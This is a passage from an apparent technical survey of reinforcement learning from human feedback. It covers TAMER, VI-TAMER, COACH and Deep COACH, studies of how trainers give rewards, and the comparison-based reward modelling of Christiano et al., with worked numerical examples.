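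Some trainers adapted. Most trainers with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than praise, and one with γ at 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. But this was often not enough, because in 35 of the 42 reward models the robot could go round some loop of cells and collect more praise than punishment each time. At every value of γ, the agents that never reached the water had the highest ratios of praise to punishment.

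This may explain why earlier systems with human trainers used low values of γ. Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely set γ below 0.9, but Knox and Stone found that Cobot had used 0.7 and the robot in the kitchen 0.75. Lower values make loops less attractive to the agent, so designers may have been offsetting trainers' generous rewards without realising it.

### Agents that look ahead

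A myopic agent learns which actions the trainer likes, which gives it a policy but not the goal behind it, so the trainer has to correct its behaviour one action at a time. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked for a way to let the agent plan without falling into loops.

They tried to fix this by letting the agent keep earning praise after it reached the goal. When the robot reached the water, the program moved it back to the start and treated this as an ordinary step in one continuing task. In the corridor, an agent that returns to cell 1 each time it leaves can collect +1 at every step, which is worth 10 when γ is 0.9. Stepping back and forth is still worth only 5.26, so the agent now walks out every time. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task, but in a task that ends at the goal, it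 can make never reaching the goal the best policy.

Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, learned a reward model from feedback as TAMER does, then planned with it using value iteration. This method repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states the agent can reach next. VI-TAMER updated all 30 cells about 40 times per step, so the robot's behaviour nearly always reflected the latest feedback.

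With 107 trainers, the differences in success between values of γ below 1 largely disappeared, though 0.99 had the highest proportion of fully successful agents. Knox and Stone say this was the first time anyone had successfully used live human feedback to train an agent that looked far ahead.

They then tested what the successful agents had learned. Of the 19 successful agents with γ at 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten starting cells off the best route. When the route was blocked just before the water, 9 of these 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 with γ at 0.9 and none with lower values. This suggests that an agent can learn from trainers' feedback where the goal is as well as which steps to take, provided that it plans ahead. The off-route test is less clear because agents with different values of γ may have visited those cells more or less often during training.

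The agent could update every state in the maze because there were only 30 cells, but this is impossible in most tasks. Knox and Stone therefore tried a version that mainly updated the states near the robot, as many practical algorithms do. Its agents took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Every state started with a value of 0, so the mostly positive feedback that had caused loops soon made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones, and the robot kept returning to them.

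Another experiment added a pit that sent the robot back to the start. In the version where reaching the pit or the water ended the attempt, agents that planned less thoroughly did better than VI-TAMER agents. Knox and Stone suspect that weaker planning made these agents less likely to find the loops. A better optimiser can make behaviour worse if the learned reward favours the wrong actions.

They recommended myopic learning for practical use at the time, and continuing tasks with a high γ for further research. This is narrower than their 2008 claim that an agent could ignore the future because trainers had already considered it. The later experiments show that myopia also protects an agent from the positive bias in people's feedback, whether or not the 2008 argument is right.

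### Standards that rise with the agent's skill

Knox and colleagues themselves raised another weakness of the original argument in 2009. If feedback is a label on an action, the same action in the same state should keep getting roughly the same feedback, and they doubted that it would. Someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall first rewards it for walking towards the wall, then only for touching the wall, and then only for touching it higher up. Similarly, people don't keep congratulating a high school student for doing long division. Knox and colleagues conjectured that trainers reward improvement and punish decline, so their standards rise as the agent gets better.

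Knox and colleagues had not tested this. They cite the falling feedback in LambdaMOO, but boredom or annoyance could equally have caused it. Their own Tetris records are just as ambiguous. Feedback per game rose until the third game and then dropped sharply, although the games lasted about as long as before. The trainers may have come to expect more, but they also said they had given up on further improvement.

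TAMER handles this by giving recent feedback more weight than old feedback, which the small updates to the linear model do automatically. This helps when the trainer starts to punish something they used to praise, but not when they merely stop praising it, because under the original rule the agent learns nothing from silence. If the dog were a TAMER agent under that rule, its estimate for walking towards the wall would stay high however long the trainer withheld the reward. Ignoring silence keeps the agent from lowering its estimates when a satisfied trainer stops giving feedback, but it also keeps the agent from learning when a trainer withholds praise because they now expect more.

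A trainer's standards may change because the trainer compares each action with what the agent usually does. A model that favours recent feedback can't represent this comparison, so it can only adjust after the standards have changed. MacGlashan and colleagues, who saw a robot trained with TAMER unlearn behaviour it had already acquired, treated the feedback itself as that comparison.

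## COACH and feedback treated as a comment on the current policy

A trainer who compares each action with the agent's usual behaviour will praise a clumsy step from an unskilled agent and punish the same step from a skilled one. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people do this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They call feedback *policy-dependent* if it changes with the policy the trainer believes the agent is following.

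### The same step after three different histories

The team asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The team told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this from earlier training, and showed them an example of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, starting with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green.

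After every step, participants gave feedback with a slider from −50 to 50. Negative values stood for scolding and a mild electric shock, positive values for praise and treats, and 0 for doing nothing. Each dog made three trips to the yellow cell, following a script that the feedback couldn't change. On the first two trips, some participants saw a bad dog, some an alright one and some a good one. On the third trip, every dog took the alright route. The team compared the feedback on the first step of that trip, because that step was the same for everyone.

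| Dog's behaviour on the first two trips | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation | Difference from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The feedback differed across the three groups (p < 0.01). People who had watched a bad dog rated the step higher than either other group (p < 0.01 for both comparisons, after correction for multiple tests), and the other two groups didn't differ significantly. Unlike the decline in Cobot's feedback, this result can't be due to tiredness or boredom, because all the participants had watched the same number of trips.

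The evidence that people judge a step less harshly after bad behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they praise the step. The positive mean was significant only in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.09.

The result for the alright dog also fits poorly with the team's theory that feedback resembles the advantage. As in the corridor, an action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, but participants gave this dog a mean of −18.3, the lowest of the three. They may have been punishing it for failing to improve, or for missing the best route. The experiment therefore shows that people's feedback depends on what they have seen the agent do, but not that it equals the advantage.

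The experiment also covers only one step in one task, with different people in each group and dogs that never learned. It can't show how one trainer's standards change as a real agent improves, or how large the effect is in other settings.

### Why the advantage function fits

MacGlashan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the advantage function is a good model of feedback, because it reproduces three strategies from animal training. Take a state with three actions whose action values are 0, 5 and 10. Assume that the agent already behaves well everywhere else, so these values stay the same while its behaviour in this state changes. A trainer whose feedback equals the advantage would respond as follows:

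| What the agent nearly always does | Feedback for the worst action | Feedback for the middle action | Feedback for the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst action | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes the middle action | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes the best action | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action earns +5 while the agent is bad at the task and −5 once the agent is good at it. MacGlashan and colleagues use the term *policy shaping* for this pattern, in which the trainer rewards a flawed action as a step in the right direction, then punishes it when the agent can do better. The dog trainer does the same by first rewarding the dog for walking towards the wall.

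*Diminishing returns* means that praise for a good action fades as the agent adopts it, here from +10 to 0. The trainer can then stop giving feedback without announcing that training is over. With *differential feedback*, larger improvements get larger reactions, so a bad agent gets +10 for the best action but only +5 for the middle one.

### What goes wrong when a learner averages the feedback

A learner that assumes fixed feedback can draw the wrong conclusion from a trainer who follows this table perfectly. The counts below are invented for illustration. Suppose the learner has logged ten judgements each of the middle action and the best action, and estimates each action's worth by averaging its judgements.

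The trainer judged the middle action eight times early in training, when the agent usually took the worst action, and twice late in training, when it usually took the best. These judgements average (8 × 5 − 2 × 5) / 10 = +3. The trainer judged the best action only once early and nine times late, because the agent rarely took that action until it had learned to. These judgements average (1 × 10 + 9 × 0) / 10 = +1. The learner therefore ranks the middle action above the best one, even though the trainer rated the best action 5 points higher at both stages.

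More data wouldn't help if the mixture of early and late judgements stayed the same. Leaving out the zeros would fix the plain average, since the best action would keep its single +10, but it wouldn't fix TAMER's gradual updates. With a separate weight for each action, a step size of 0.1 and the early judgements first, the middle action ends at 1.36. The best action ends at 0.39 if the learner counts the zeros and at 1.0 if it skips them. Both values are below the middle action's, even though this rule gives more weight to recent feedback.

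### How COACH learns

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to use such feedback without averaging it. In an actor-critic algorithm, the *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* normally estimates the value of each state. After each step, the critic computes how much better or worse the result was than it predicted, and the actor adjusts its action probabilities accordingly. If the critic is accurate, this difference equals the action's advantage on average. If people's feedback already is the advantage, a person can replace the critic.

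Let θ be the parameters of the policy, α the step size and *f* the feedback on action *a* in state *s*. The update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}.$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves them in that direction, and negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for the agent getting more updates for actions it takes often.

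In the corridor from the introduction, stepping right in cell 3 had an advantage of +5 for an agent that tossed a coin at every step. Suppose the agent has a numerical preference for each direction and turns them into probabilities with a softmax function, which gives higher preferences higher probabilities. Both preferences start at 0. With α = 0.1, feedback of +5 raises the preference for right to 0.25 and lowers the one for left to −0.25, so the probability of stepping right rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. Once the agent always steps right, the advantage is 0 and the policy stops changing. The policy also stays the same when a satisfied trainer gives no feedback.

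COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average feedback for each action equals

$$Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s),$$

where *v(s)* can be any number that depends only on the state. The advantage meets this condition, and so does the action value itself. The agent must also choose its actions according to its policy and learn from the states that this policy visits. Under this condition, a trainer can be too generous without misleading the agent, as long as they add the same amount of praise to every action in a state. That would be useful, given how strongly TAMER's trainers favoured praise. But a trainer who is generous only about some actions breaks the condition.

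The main difficulty is that the feedback has to reflect the agent's current policy. As MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge, the trainer would need to "peer inside" the learner to see that policy, and in practice can only estimate it by watching. The trainer would also need to know how well the agent will do after the action if it keeps following the same policy. People may have a rough sense of this, but few would work out that a step right is worth exactly 5 points to a coin-tossing agent.

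### Whether people track the policy, and what they mean by a reward

Two members of the COACH team, Ho and Littman, also studied how people teach with rewards. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), participants trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine cells. Each dog had to follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house, and keep out of the garden that filled the other four cells.

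In one experiment, 37 people trained a scripted dog that improved over several days. At the end of each day they rated its ability, and their ratings closely followed how often the script made it choose the right move (an average correlation of 0.95). Their ratings of how much it had improved since the day before were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.44. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, gives 0.85 for improvement instead. The participants only had to judge the dog's general competence, whereas COACH's condition requires people to know what the agent tends to do in each state.

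The dog's trainers also gave smaller rewards as it improved. In a follow-up in which the dog behaved perfectly for seven days in a row, rewards for correct steps along the path fell steadily but were still about 0.43 on the eighth day, on a scale from −1 to 1 where "Good dog!" was 0.5. The trainers' feedback therefore did show diminishing returns in this task, but they were still praising steps whose advantage had long since fallen to zero.

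Ho and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people use rewards as incentives or as signals. If rewards are incentives, trainers should avoid rewarding the dog for going round in circles. In another experiment, 39 people each judged every possible move once, with a different dog for each move. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that would have made some loop worthwhile for the dog, judging by what they themselves said dogs would prefer. On average, a dog that went most of the way to the house and returned to the start through the garden would have made a net gain of 1.2 points. However, trainers didn't all use feedback to signal the same thing. One large group rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, while another rewarded any move along the path, even away from the house.

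The team then had 180 people train dogs that actually learned from their feedback. Some dogs tried to maximise their rewards, while others treated each reaction as evidence of whether their action was correct. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. The reward-maximising dogs stayed outside to collect more praise, and their trainers didn't respond by cutting the rewards.

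These experiments are strong evidence against treating feedback as a reward to maximise. They support COACH less directly, because the successful dogs were built on the assumption that a correct action always deserves approval, whatever the dog's current policy. Ho and colleagues admitted in 2015 that this assumption could not explain why rewards diminish. But the dogs still learned the task, so an agent may not need to account for how feedback depends on its policy when a task is this small.

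### Training a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose one of five actions: move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. A co-author trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller, whose buttons gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1.

At this speed, the trainer needs to influence more than one action with each press, so COACH keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running total of past gradients in which older ones count less. For presses of +1 or −1, an action's credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, it faded so slowly that an action from two minutes earlier still got about 70% of the full credit. COACH also applies feedback to what the robot was doing six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.

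As with TAMER, COACH's eligibility trace can apply feedback to actions that the trainer didn't mean to judge. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH with a trace still converges if feedback equals the advantage. The expected advantage of any later action is zero while the agent follows its policy, so the extra credit cancels out on average. Real feedback, given as presses of +1, +4 and −1, doesn't exactly equal the advantage.

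The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result:

- follow a pink ball;
- approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near;
- back away from the ball when it was near and turn away when it was far;
- go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder with an orange top;
- go to the cylinder.

For the last behavior, going to the cylinder, the trainer used the ball as a lure. They first taught the robot to follow the ball, then led it to the cylinder and pressed +4 to reinforce everything it had done on the way. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

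TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two, and it kept forgetting what it had learned. The team then designed a test to show why. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first used many rapid presses to teach it to stay still, which TAMER added up into a large reward, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

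TAMER had treated the single press as a new label for staying. The label was lower than TAMER's estimate, so TAMER reduced the estimate until driving forward had the higher one. With COACH, any positive feedback, however small, makes staying more likely. The difference matters when a trainer praises an action less and less over time, a pattern called diminishing returns, because a TAMER agent would gradually lower its estimate of that action.

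The study shows that COACH can work on a real robot and that TAMER can fail in this way, but not how often either happens with ordinary trainers. The only trainer knew how COACH worked and used the strategies it was built for, and the long trace let COACH reinforce whole sequences, which TAMER couldn't do.

### Deep COACH

COACH relied on hand-designed image features for the ball and the cylinder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues replaced the simple policy with a neural network that worked from raw images in the video game Minecraft. To reduce the feedback needed, they first trained part of the network, without human judgements, to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images from the game.

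Deep COACH also reuses each piece of feedback. It stores the feedback with up to ten of the steps that led to it, and repeatedly updates the policy on random samples from this store. Another term in the update keeps the action probabilities fairly even, so a few pieces of feedback are enough to change what the agent does.

Two of the authors trained agents to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room and to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred pieces of feedback. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block reliably, but when patrolling it often stopped and sometimes got stuck turning left and right. The original COACH, with a linear policy on the same compressed images, failed at both tasks. The team ran only five trials of one task and three of the other, and left tests with inexperienced trainers to future work.

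Reusing old feedback is risky if it was a comment on an old policy. For example, praise for the middle action may still be stored after the agent has learned the best one. Deep COACH multiplies each stored step by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time, so actions the agent has since abandoned count for less. In theory, this weighting also corrects for the trainer having judged actions against an old policy. Such judgments shift the feedback for every action in a state by the same amount, and the shift cancels out on average if the agent chose its actions at random according to its policy. But Deep COACH always takes the most probable action, because trainers found random behaviour hard to judge, so the shift may not cancel out.

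Arumugam and colleagues saw trainers give less feedback as the agent improved, and took this as a sign of policy dependence. This is weak evidence, because most of the feedback in the gold block task was punishment for early mistakes, and a trainer with completely fixed standards would also punish less once the agent made fewer mistakes. Feedback to Deep TAMER also fell over time.

### Evidence since 2024

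More recent work has mostly built on the idea of policy-dependent feedback without repeating the dog experiment. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the agent's current policy among the contextual factors that affect feedback, and suggests measuring feedback throughout training to detect this effect. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of ways to adjust rewards during training, still cites the 2017 result as its evidence that feedback depends on the policy.

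Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for changing standards in a much larger set of recordings. Fifty people had given continuous feedback between −1 and 1 while agents learned three video games, for five minutes in one game and ten in each of the others. Ji and Chen expected people to reward exploration early and want more purposeful behaviour later. They used an image-recognition network to encode short clips of play, then plotted the clips so that similar ones appeared close together. Clips that looked alike often had very different ratings, especially in the two games that required more exploration.

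This fits rising standards, but also fatigue, lapses of attention or inconsistency. Each clip contained only three images, so people may also have been reacting to something that happened just before the clip. To isolate the effect of the policy, researchers would have to show people the same behaviour at the same point in training after different histories, as the dog experiment did.

Ji and Chen propose a remedy that doesn't depend on the cause. They assume that a person's standards hardly change within five seconds, so they compare only clips from the same five-second window. The clip with a clearly higher rating counts as better, and nearly equal ratings count as a tie. They fit a reward model to these comparisons instead of the raw ratings. When people gave good-quality feedback, agents trained this way did better than agents trained with a model of the raw ratings.

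In the example with three actions, this would correct the ranking. The best action gets 10 and the middle one 5 early in training, and they get 0 and −5 late in training, so every comparison within the same period favours the best action. However, the person has to rate both actions within a few seconds, and an agent that nearly always picks the same action may not show them both. Asking people to compare two recorded clips avoids that problem, because the designer can choose which clips to put side by side.

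## Comparisons as evidence of a hidden reward, and the method of Christiano et al.

A person comparing two clips side by side can judge both by the same standard, even if that standard has risen since training began. Their choice is then evidence of what they want the agent to achieve. Christiano and colleagues made this idea precise by assuming that the person has a reward function in mind and tends to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. A program estimates this reward function from hundreds or thousands of choices, and the agent learns to maximise the estimated reward.

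### Preference-based methods before 2017

Several teams had already trained agents from comparisons, but only on small problems and with assumptions that would fail on Atari.

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, tried to do without numerical rewards. One of their test cases was chemotherapy, where earlier researchers had set the reward for a patient's death at −60, a value Fürnkranz and colleagues considered largely arbitrary. They instead compared simulated treatments directly. A treatment the patient survived was better than one the patient did not. If the patient survived both, the better treatment had to be at least as good on both tumour size and toxicity. In each state, their program took every pair of doses, simulated the rest of the treatment ten times for each dose, and compared the outcomes. With four doses, this takes 60 comparisons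 per state. If people made these comparisons, the 5,500 used in an Atari run would cover only about 92 states. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which Fürnkranz and colleagues call "a strong prerequisite".

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarms of robots without a simulator. Their robot demonstrates a whole run, and an expert ranks it against the best run so far. The same team's next method, *APRIL* (2012), chooses more carefully which run to demonstrate. It describes each run by the share of time the agent spends in various groups of similar sensor and motor readings, and scores the run with a weighted sum of those shares. APRIL forms the groups automatically, although Christiano's team calls such features hand-coded. On two small simulated tasks, it matched inverse reinforcement learning after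 about 15 rankings. *Programming by Feedback* (2014), by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, also allowed for human error.

A weighted sum of time shares ignores the order of events and seems unlikely to capture what matters on an Atari screen. Whole runs also take a long time to watch. By using clips instead of whole runs, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's team, with less than ten times as much human time.

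Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used pairs of short clips that began from the same state. They assumed the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip closer to what that policy would do. Their program measures closeness by adding up the differences between states and between actions at each step. This makes sense for the angle and speed of a pole on a cart, but two Atari screens can differ by only a few pixels even when one shows a ball saved and the other a ball missed. The method also needs a simulator and a supply of sensible starting states. For a bicycle-balancing task, they had to start every clip near balance, because from most other positions the bicycle would fall whatever the rider did.

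Programs stood in for the human judges in the experiments with chemotherapy, APRIL and Wilson's clips. Wilson's simulated expert even chose its answers according to the model of choice built into the learner, so the experiments could not show whether the method would work with real people.

### What the person is assumed to want

Let a clip σ be a sequence of observations and actions. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function *r* *generates* a person's preferences if the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 whenever

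$$\sum_t r(o_t^1, a_t^1) > \sum_t r(o_t^2, a_t^2),$$

where $o_t^1$ and $a_t^1$ are the observation and action at step *t* of clip 1. In a benchmark with a known score, researchers can use the score as *r* and check how much of it the agent earns. For a backflip there is no such score, so they have to watch the agent and judge whether it does what they asked.

The method of Christiano et al. differs from TAMER, whose model predicts the feedback itself. In the newer method, the feedback is a choice, the model estimates a hidden reward that would explain that choice, and the agent takes later rewards into account. Unlike COACH, the method assumes that the value of an event stays the same as the agent improves.

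The instructions to the contractors fit these assumptions. Contractors had to choose the clip in which better things happened, considering only what they saw in the clips. On Atari, they were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and how many lives it had left. They were to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when it began, but as definitely bad if it showed the agent dying. They were also told to play each game for five minutes first, because short clips can be hard to understand for someone who has never played.

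For the robot tasks, the contractors' instructions ranked the goals. Hopper's first priority was to move to the right, and its height only broke ties. The contractors were therefore judging against a written description of the task, which is easier than deciding what a good result would be. The researchers themselves gave the feedback for new behaviours such as the backflip.

### Three processes running at the same time

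The policy and the reward model, written $\hat{r}$, are both neural networks. Three processes connect them:

1. The agent acts in the game or robot simulator. The reward model supplies a reward for each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total.
2. A program cuts clips from the agent's recorded behaviour and sends pairs of them to a person, who compares them.
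3. Another program adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the person's answers, then passes the updated model back to the first process.

The processes run *asynchronously*, so none waits for the others. This matters because people are much slower than the agent. On Atari, the agent took more than 2,000 steps in the roughly four seconds a contractor needed to make a comparison. It kept learning from the latest version of the reward model even when no contractor was working.

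COACH and similar methods learn only while a trainer is giving feedback, which Christiano and colleagues considered infeasible for games that take thousands of hours of experience to learn.

### Two clips and four possible answers

On Atari, the clips have 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds of play. For the robots, they last 1.5 seconds, which is between 15 and 60 steps depending on the task.

The clips in a pair usually begin from different states, because the program takes them from the agent's past behavior. One clip may therefore start from a much easier state than the other. Wilson's method avoided this by starting both clips from the same state, but Christiano's team did not want to rely on resetting the system to a chosen state.

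With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length, and the team tried to choose the shortest length at which this was true.

The person can give one of four answers, each with its own arrow key. The program stores the two clips and two numbers, μ(1) and μ(2), which show how the preference is divided between the clips.

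| Answer | μ(1) | μ(2) |
|---|---|---|
| The first clip is better | 1 | 0 |
| The second clip is better | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Can't tell | not stored | not stored |

When a person marks two clips as a tie, the reward model is trained to give them similar totals. The program discards pairs marked "can't tell", because that answer gives no information about how the totals compare. In a task where the robot has to balance a pendulum, for example, contractors were told to choose "tie" if the pendulum had fallen in both clips, but were warned that many clips would be impossible to judge because it was off the screen.

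### From total rewards to a probability

Real people sometimes choose the worse clip, especially when there is little between the two. The method therefore turns the difference in total reward into a probability. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the totals that the reward model predicts for the two clips. The probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}.$$

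This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from pairwise comparisons. It is closely related to the Elo rating system in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a game. Here the clips correspond to players, and their total rewards correspond to ratings. One unit of reward corresponds to about 174 points on the usual Elo scale.

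Suppose each clip has three steps. The reward model gives the steps of the first clip 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and those of the second 1, 1 and 0. The totals are 3 and 2, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^2} = \frac{20.09}{20.09 + 7.39} \approx 0.731.$$

Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same result, because only the difference matters.

The formula gives every step of the clip equal weight, as if the person did not care when something good happened. But the agent discounts later rewards, so with γ at 0.99 it values a reward at the last step of a 25-step clip at about 79% of the same reward at the first step. Christiano and colleagues say it would also have been reasonable to include discounting in the formula or to estimate how much each person discounts.

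### Allowing for careless answers

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference between the clips grows. If the totals differ by 10, the formula predicts that a person will pick the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. But someone may press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. The team therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Since half of the random answers favour each clip, the probability becomes

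$$\hat{P}' = 0.9\,\hat{P} + 0.05.$$

In the example, this lowers 0.731 to 0.708. No prediction can be higher than 0.95 or lower than 0.05.

To fit the reward model, the program minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which measures how badly the predictions match the answers. For each stored comparison, the loss is

$$-\mu(1)\,\log \hat{P}' - \mu(2)\,\log\,(1 - \hat{P}'),$$

where $1 - \hat{P}'$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the second clip. The program adds up the losses over all the comparisons. If the person prefers the first clip in the example, the loss is −log 0.708, or 0.345. If they prefer the second, it is −log 0.292, or 1.231. If they choose "tie", it is the average of the two, 0.788. The loss for a tie would be lowest, at 0.693, if the model gave both clips the same total.

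These are the figures for other differences between the totals:

| Difference in total reward | Probability by the plain formula | Probability with random answers | Loss if the person picks the higher total | Loss if the person picks the lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.345 | 1.231 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 0.097 | 2.379 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.94996 | 0.051 | 2.995 |

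Without the allowance for random answers, the loss in the bottom right-hand corner would be 10. More importantly, that one slip would make the program push the two totals together almost as hard as it can. With the allowance, the push is more than a thousand times weaker, so an occasional wrong key press does little harm to a reward model that is otherwise right. But the program will also largely ignore a correct answer if the model confidently predicts the opposite.

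Suppose each of the six steps in the example has its own adjustable reward, and the person picks the first clip. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises each reward in the first clip by 0.025 and lowers each reward in the second by the same amount. The clips' total rewards become 3.075 and 1.925, and the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip rises from 0.708 to 0.734.

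All three steps of the preferred clip get the same increase, because the person did not indicate which steps mattered. The real model is a neural network, so changing its prediction for one step also changes its predictions for similar steps. If empty sky appears equally often in preferred and rejected clips, the increases and decreases in its predicted reward will tend to cancel out. If shooting an enemy ship appears in many preferred clips, its predicted reward will keep rising until the predictions match people's choices.

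On Atari, the model predicts a reward from four consecutive frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, and doesn't take the agent's actions as input. Its network has four small convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image. For the robots, the network has two layers of 64 units.

### Averaging three reward models

A single network can fit a few hundred comparisons and still give arbitrary rewards in situations nobody has judged. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained an *ensemble* of three reward models and averaged their predictions.

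Each model gets its own training set. If there are 1,000 stored comparisons, the program draws 1,000 times at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some comparisons appear several times, while about 37% (1/*e*) do not appear at all. The three models therefore learn from different samples of the same comparisons, and their predictions tend to agree where the evidence is strong.

For each model, the program also holds out 1/*e* of the data as a validation set, to test how well the model predicts answers it wasn't trained on. If the model does much worse on these than on its training data, it has memorised individual comparisons instead of learning what people prefer. To prevent this, the program adds a penalty for large network weights, known as ℓ2 regularisation. It adjusts the strength of the penalty during training to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training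 loss. With a training loss of 0.40, for example, the validation loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. The program strengthens the penalty if the validation loss is above this range, and can weaken it if the loss is below, so that the model fits the answers more closely. Adjusting the penalty is useful because the right strength for 500 comparisons is unlikely to be right for 3,000.

On Atari, the program also uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one part.

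Before averaging the models, the program normalises each one, shifting and rescaling its rewards so that they have the same mean and spread. Suppose that two models give these rewards to three situations:

| | Situation A | Situation B | Situation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Plain average | 5.5 | 16 | 11.5 |
| Average after normalising | −1.22 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

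The plain average gives the same ranking as model 2 only because model 2's numbers are larger. After normalising, the models have equal influence. Each ranks A lowest, but they rank B and C differently, so B and C tie.

The program also normalises the rewards it passes to the agent so that they have a mean of zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The team could then keep the usual settings of the reinforcement learning algorithms, which work best with rewards of a certain size.

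Shifting every reward by the same amount would be risky if the agent could end an episode early. Higher rewards could make it avoid the goal, as in Knox and Stone's maze, and lower ones could make it end the episode too soon. Christiano's team removed early endings, but for a different reason. In many benchmarks, the episode ends when the robot falls over or the player dies, which gives the agent a hint about the task that did not come from a person. The team replaced the robots' early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from feedback. On Atari, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so that it experienced one continuous game. They also blacked out the score on the screen, since a reward model could have learned to read it.

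### Choosing which clips to compare

The agent produces far more clips than people can judge, so the program has to choose. It draws ten times as many random pairs as it needs, asks each of the three reward models for a prediction, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Suppose that these are the models' probabilities that a person will prefer the first clip:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance |
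|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.087 |

The program would send pair C to a person. The models' predictions already agree on the likely answer for pair A. They also agree for pair B, where the two clips may be equally good. Pair C has the same average prediction as pair B, but the individual predictions conflict, so the person's answer can help correct at least one of the models.

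Wilson's team had used a similar rule. Their program sampled two policies that fitted the expert's earlier answers and looked for a starting state from which they would behave very differently. The team also tried choosing the question whose answer was expected to change the program's estimate most. In Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 500 random ones, but choosing questions carefully made little difference in two of the team's four tasks.

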